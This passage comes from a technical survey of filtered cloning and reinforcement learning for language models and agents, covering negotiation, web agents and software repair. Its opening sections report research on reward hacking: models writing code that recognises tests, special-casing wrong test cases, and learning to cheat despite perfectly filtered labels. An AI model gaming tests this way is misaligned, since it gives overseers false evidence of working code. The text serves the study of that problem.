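Checking the reasoning can help if the check is accurate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments, using policy gradients instead of cloning, in which a model had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. With an exact check of the explanation, the average score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another. A reward based only on the outcome gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, and its score ended at 0.71. Another check tested only whether the cited features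 were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. A filter based on that check would keep the padded explanations.

Cheating is a more serious problem because it can pass more often than honest work. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts at programming tasks, for example by writing code that recognises the tests, and that cheating always passes. Suppose also that its honest attempts pass 40% of the time and that training does not change this rate. Each round of filtered cloning then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.4, or 2.5. After five rounds, the pass rate has risen from 43% to 90%, but the model cheats in 84% of its attempts. The share of all attempts that are honest and pass has fallen from 38% to 6.5%.

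The developer cannot detect this from the pass rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a more general limit. The record of a training run contains the prompts, the answers, the checker's marks and anything calculated from them. If a set of passing answers could be either correct or false successes, the record is the same in both cases, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell which they are. The developer needs other evidence of correctness, such as human review or additional tests.

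The damage from a few missed cheats also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems and 26 ways to cheat on them. GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some of these cheats also used others absent from the training data. Qwen 3 models did so to a significant degree only when explicitly asked to cheat.

### Cheating after a perfect filter

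Removing every cheating answer may not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write special code for the wrong case, which counted as cheating. The experiment had these steps:

1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if this requires special code for incorrect ones. With this instruction, it cheated in 28% of its answers.
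2. Sample ten answers per problem and select honest ones.
3. Remove any remaining cheats with a language-model judge and manual checks, which left 146 honest answers.
4. Train the model on these answers, including their written reasoning, but without the instruction to cheat.
5. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

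The honest answers still showed the influence of the instruction. In the training data, 50% of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% said the aim was to pass them and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Some discussed special code before arriving at an honest solution. The filter checked the final code, but the model also learned to reproduce the reasoning, which sometimes led it to cheat on new problems.

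This does not contradict the guarantee for filtered cloning, which compares the clone with the policy that produced the data in the same situation. The data came from the model with the instruction to cheat, so the guarantee doesn't cover how the clone behaves without that instruction, when the original model was more honest. When the instruction stayed in place, cheating fell, as the theory would predict. STaR's second pass changes the prompt in a similar way. The model reasons back from a correct answer it has been given, then trains on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt.

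One reader of the post suggested that some cheats had slipped through the filter. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check many answers by hand, and that this had caught two or three cheats the judge had missed. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested that the filter had mainly removed problems on which cheating came naturally, leaving those on which the model talked about cheating but had little opportunity to do it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem with frequent cheating usually yields at least one honest answer. Several readers wanted the model trained on the code alone, to test whether the reasoning caused the effect, and Azarbal agreed this would be valuable.

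The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, again without the instruction. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Every model still ended up cheating more than it did when the instruction stayed in the training prompts. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

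Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can reduce cheating. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* (2025), the same team asked GPT-4.1-mini to complete tasks with easily exploited scoring rules, such as counting keywords. They trained the model on the highest-scoring of 50 answers, and it learned to exploit such rules. It did not learn to do so when the training prompts were more permissive of exploitation than those used to generate the answers. The model probably learned to associate exploitation with permission and so did not carry it over to ordinary prompts.

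## Language models in dialogue games and long tasks

In a negotiation or on a website, a language model writes only some of the text. A partner or a computer system replies after each turn, and may reply differently to the same turn next time. Transitions are therefore not deterministic, unlike those in single answers, and even a perfect clone of the successful runs can fail.

Small mistakes are another problem in long tasks. Suppose a bad step occurs in 20% of runs and lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. It then appears in

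0.2 × 0.45 / (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 18.4%

of the successful runs, so the filter hardly reduces it. A run of 40 turns can contain several such steps.

Some successes are due to an easy task or a helpful partner. An ideal clone can correct for task difficulty because it compares actions only within the same situation. But most successful runs come from easy tasks, so a real network is trained on few examples of how to act in difficult ones. If the partner's helpfulness isn't visible, even an ideal clone copies turns that worked only because the partner made up for them, just as it copies attacks that worked only against weak opponents.

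### Guessing games and chess

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of text-based tasks in which many recorded successes were due to luck. In the maze, 85% of the recorded moves were random, and only runs that began near the goal reached it. In a car-selling dialogue, each type of seller did well with one type of buyer and often failed with the others.

They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a language model that was small even for 2023. The filter kept successful runs in the maze, house navigation and chess tasks, the top 30% of runs in the word-guessing game Wordle, and the top 10% in the dialogues. Two other methods, Monte Carlo returns and ILQL, used the same recordings to estimate values. Monte Carlo returns learns to predict the return that followed each token. ILQL also uses the estimated value of the next situation, so it can combine parts of different runs.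 PPO also collected new games. In the table, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average in the recordings and 100 is the highest possible.

| Task | Cloning all runs | Filtered cloning | Monte Carlo returns | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| House navigation | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
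| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess my city | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car selling | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

The filter helped in the dialogues and in the maze and navigation tasks, but in every row at least one value-based method beat it. The methods were given the same recorded data but not the same amount of computation, because the value-based methods continued training from a finished clone.

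Filtered cloning did worst in chess. In full games, 35% of the moves it tried were illegal, compared with 25% for the clone of all games. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to the filtered clone's training positions, which came only from games that White won. The clone won none of its own games and soon reached positions unlike those in its training data. The chess scores near 50 are misleading because the bottom of the scale is a return of −401, which a player could get only by making hundreds of illegal moves.

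The endgame score is also misleading, but in the other direction. The filtered clone won 26.4% of its endgames and the clone of all games won 26.2%, so the filter made almost no difference to the win rate. The filtered clone scored lower because it lost a point for each illegal move and made roughly 0.6 of them per game, compared with 0.1 for the unfiltered clone. The agent trained with Monte Carlo returns won 69.3% of its endgames, and the one trained with PPO won 88.4%.

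The filter achieved so little because a program that copied the winners still learned mostly from random moves. In the endgame recordings, a chess engine had chosen 38.3% of the moves in all the games and 41.8% of the moves in the won games, and the rest were random.

The Monte Carlo returns method did much better than the win filter using the same game results because it can favour higher-value tokens more strongly. It adds a multiple of each token's estimated value to the clone's score for that token before turning the scores into probabilities. For endgames the multiple was 8. With that multiple, if one choice has a value of 0.9 and another 0.8, the method raises the odds of the better one by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. The win filter raises them by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

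When the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered clone on the games PPO had collected during its own training, the clone's win rate rose from 26% to at most 41%. This was less than half of PPO's win rate, so better games alone did not make up the difference.

### Negotiating with a copy

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested repeated filtered cloning on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls, but each has private point values for them. They discuss how to divide the items, and then each submits a private list of the items it will take. If the two lists add up to the full set, each player gets the points for its own items, up to 10. Otherwise both get nothing.

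The researchers changed the objective by setting a player's reward to X + λY, where X is the player's own points and Y is the partner's. Only the player's own points count when λ = 0, the players share a joint score when λ = 1, and one player's gain is the other's loss when λ = −1. In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers trained it on the dialogues with above-average rewards. The table shows average scores before training and the best scores over up to ten rounds.

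| Objective | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Copy of the model | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Own points | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Joint points | Copy of the model | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Joint points | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Two copies playing together can average at most 7.5 for own points and 15 for joint points, so the final scores were fairly close to the limit. The gains also carried over to games with people, who had played no part in the training.

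However, the model mainly learned to complete the game. Before training, it often invented items or submitted lists that contradicted the discussion. When only its own points counted, training raised the share of games against a copy that ended in agreement from 6.8% to 96.4%. This 14-fold increase is about the same as the increase in the average score. Counting only the games with people that ended in agreement, its score did not improve over the rounds. Even after training, only 49% of its games with people ended in a division that neither player could improve on without costing the other points.

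The filter is well suited to teaching the rules, because breaking them usually turns a good score into zero, whereas a slightly better bargain adds only a point or two. Once most games end in agreement, an above-average score may also be due only to item values that happened to suit both players. Liao and colleagues expect that closing the remaining gap may require methods other than filtered cloning.

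When players were scored on their joint points, the untrained model averaged 4.6 with people but only 0.7 with a copy of itself, because people suggested which items each side should take. When each player was scored only on their own points, people had less reason to help, and the model averaged 0.8 with them.

The training failed under strict competition. Few games had a positive score, so the researchers also kept games with a score of zero that ended in agreement. The model then learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. When two copies both made this mistake, their lists still added up to the full set, so their games passed the filter. Copies of the model agreed with each other more often, but the model did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it failed to reach agreement in about 95% of games with people.

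Liao and colleagues also cloned human play by training GPT-3.5 on 300 human games in which the players had scored. This model averaged 4.8 points against people, almost the same as the model trained only by self-play. Two further rounds of self-play raised its average to 5.7. The two models in the first comparison did not have equal amounts of data. The one trained only by self-play had up to 5,000 games to learn from, though those games needed no human players.

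### Apps and websites

An agent that controls a phone has to deal with websites that change their layout, show pop-up advertisements and sometimes block automated visitors. *DigiRL* (2024) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to carry out instructions on Android phones, such as finding a product in an online shop. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether each run had succeeded, with an average error of 2.8% compared with human judgements. When the researchers stopped training the agent and kept using it, its success rate fell within days as the websites changed.

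The method, also called DigiRL, still trains by cloning but filters steps as well as runs. One network estimates the chance of completing a given instruction, and the program prefers successful runs on instructions where this chance was low. A second network estimates the chance of success from the current screen. The program scores each step by combining the run's final result with the change in this estimate, and copies the step only if the score is high enough. In the experiments that used only recorded data, the researchers left out the preference for difficult instructions and used all the successful runs.

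*Digi-Q* (2025) and *Beyond Syntax* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later compared filtered cloning with DigiRL again. *Beyond Syntax* also used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites. The table gives success rates on test tasks, which for WebArena-Lite were also the training tasks.

| Source | Tasks | Training runs for each method | Filtered cloning | DigiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DigiRL* | General | About 1,500 recorded | 50.7% | 62.8% |
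| *DigiRL* | Shopping | About 1,500 recorded | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| *DigiRL* | General | About 500 recorded, 1,000 new | 61.5% | 71.9% |
| *DigiRL* | Shopping | About 500 recorded, 1,000 new | 57.8% | 67.2% |
| *Digi-Q* | General | 1,008 recorded | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| *Digi-Q* | Shopping | 1,296 recorded | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| *Beyond Syntax* | General | 1,000 | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| *Beyond Syntax* | Shopping | 1,000 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
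| *Beyond Syntax* | WebArena-Lite | 1,000 | 23.0% | 30.3% |

DigiRL was ahead in seven of the nine comparisons, level in one and well behind in one. Each phone test used 96 instructions, so a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Several of the differences could therefore be due to chance. The two methods had about the same number of runs and started from the same model, but DigiRL needed extra computation for its value networks. Results from different papers are not comparable, because the websites changed from one paper to the next.

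*Digi-Q* also introduced a method of that name, which reached 71.2% on the general tasks and 58.0% on shopping with the same recordings. DigiRL can copy only actions that appear in the recordings. Digi-Q has a clone suggest 16 actions for each screen, estimates each action's value and trains the agent to copy the best one if its value is above average. This is expert cloning with a learned value estimate in place of the expert.

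In one comparison on the shopping tasks, the researchers changed only how the agent learned from a fixed set of value estimates. The agent that had made the recordings succeeded in 25.0% of tasks. Copying the recorded actions, with more weight on those with higher estimated value, gave a success rate of 19.4%. REINFORCE gave 37.5%, and copying the best of 16 suggestions gave 58.0%. Reweighting cannot supply a better action when the only one recorded for a screen is poor.

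The value estimates were difficult to train. An ordinary vision-language model is not sensitive enough to what an action will do, so the researchers first trained theirs to predict whether an action would change the screen. Skipping this stage reduced the agent's success rate from 58.0% to 31.9%. The success rate was 37.5% when the network learned values only from the final results, without using the estimated value of the next screen.

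### An expert that takes over halfway

In software repair, a developer can check each run automatically by running the corrected program's tests. Runs can last up to 80 turns, and over that length a student model can drift far from anything its expert did. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift by turning the history of each run into a list of numbers and calculating the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept growing afterwards, even though the students had trained on the expert's runs.

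DAgger would ask the expert for a label at each of the student's turns, but a test suite can't judge a single label. Lauffer and colleagues instead let the expert finish the job:

1. The student starts on a problem and works for a random number of turns, up to 30.
2. The expert takes over, without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns, and continues to the end.
3. The developer discards the run if the student finished before the switch, if the result fails the tests or if the run contains long repetitive loops.
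4. The student trains on the expert's turns only. The student's own turns stay in the text as context.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. The student had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's runs. The table shows how many of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, the student solved after further training.

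| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, without removing loops | 36.4% |
| The same, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |

The model trained on 961 corrections and 961 expert runs solved 23 more problems than the model trained on 2,000 expert runs alone, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The number of runs is almost equal, and the corrections contain fewer expert turns because the student wrote the beginning of each. However, the two datasets differed in their underlying problems and in the computation needed to collect them. For two independent tests on 500 problems each, the standard error of such a difference would be about 3 points. Testing both models on the same problems makes it smaller, but a single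 comparison of this size is still only moderate evidence.

Cloning its own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter student perform much worse, although every run had passed the tests and the researchers had removed the loops. Cloning made little difference in a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student. Plain filtered cloning worked well in single-answer mathematics, but in a long run, passing the tests is weak evidence that each of the many turns was good.

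The last row of the table suggests that the student's own turns were the problem, because adding them to the training data cancelled almost all of the benefit of training on the expert's turns. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures. It attributed 47% of unsuccessful repairs to not following instructions when the student had trained on both sets of turns, compared with 24% when the student had trained only on the expert's.

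The loops are an extreme case of success on an easy task. Some agents repeated the same action or read files 20 times in a row and still solved the problem. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, such runs made up 3.6% of the successful ones, but leaving them in the training set lowered the final result by 3.6 percentage points. One long loop adds many nearly identical steps to the training set, so it can affect the model more than several good repairs do.

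### Credit for single steps

Removing loops cuts some bad steps from successful runs, and DigiRL's value estimates can identify less obvious ones. Tang, Luo and colleagues compare each step with the action a stronger model would take on the same screen. Their method predicts how each action would change the screen and rewards the agent if the changes are similar, so the agent still gets credit for choosing a different button with the same effect. On WebArena-Lite, the extra reward raised filtered cloning from 23.0% to 25.5% and DigiRL from 30.3% to 32.1%, a gain of only three or four tasks in each case. The agents with the extra reward also had information from the stronger model that the others lacked, so the comparison does not hold information equal.

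Failed runs contain good steps too. Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug in a cupboard. It washes the mug in two attempts, but puts it away in the first and leaves it on a shelf in the second. Filtered cloning learns from the first attempt to wash the mug, and ignores the second. A reinforcement learning algorithm that judges steps by the final result handles the second attempt worse, because it makes washing the mug less likely.

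Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, try to recover credit for such steps without training a value network. They start from GiGPO, which compares each attempt at a task with the average of a group, as GRPO does. Where several attempts pass through the same situation, it also compares the returns that followed. The new method adds credit to the failed attempts in these steps:

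1. Choose the longest successful attempt in the group as a reference.
2. Use an existing text-comparison model to score the similarity M between each failed step and each reference step. The text of a step includes both the situation and the action.
3. Give credit to a failed step if M is above a threshold θ and the matching reference step comes later than every reference step already used for that attempt.
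4. Set the credit to (M − λ) / (1 − λ), where λ is the similarity at which credit begins, or to zero if M is below λ. Multiply it by a fixed weight and add it to the step's return.

If λ is 0.5 and the two mug-washing steps have a similarity of 0.9, the credit is 0.8 before weighting. The failed attempt still counts as a failure, so the method offsets only part of the penalty. The third step stops an agent from earning credit by washing the mug repeatedly. The program also processes the failed steps out of their original order. Otherwise, early steps that appear in almost every attempt, such as walking around the room, would use up much of the reference.

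The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Model | Tasks | GiGPO | With added credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Household | 86.7% | 93.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Shopping | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Household | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | Shopping | 72.8% | 77.5% |

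For the smaller model, the largest gains came in household tasks where failed attempts often make partial progress. Success at placing two objects, for example, rose from 76.4% to 90.9%. Xu and colleagues used the same settings and number of training steps as GiGPO, but each step took about 10% longer because of the time spent comparing the texts. They took GiGPO's scores from its paper instead of rerunning it, so differences in the software or test conditions may account for part of the gain.

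It is less clear which parts of the method matter. Success on the household tasks fell to 90.4% when the program processed steps in their original order, to 90.1% when it allowed repeated credit and to 91.7% when it used the shortest successful attempt as the reference. But each figure averages only three training runs, and the full method's results had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

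The method does not correct bad steps in successful attempts and may spread them. The longest success is the most likely to contain detours, and a failed step that matches a detour also receives credit. If every attempt in a group fails, the method has no reference and does nothing.

Steps with similar text can also differ in quality. In household tasks, a step that resembles one from a successful attempt usually has a similar effect, but in mathematics a correct line and a wrong one may differ by a single sign. Xu and colleagues found no clear improvement when they tried the method on mathematics and programming.
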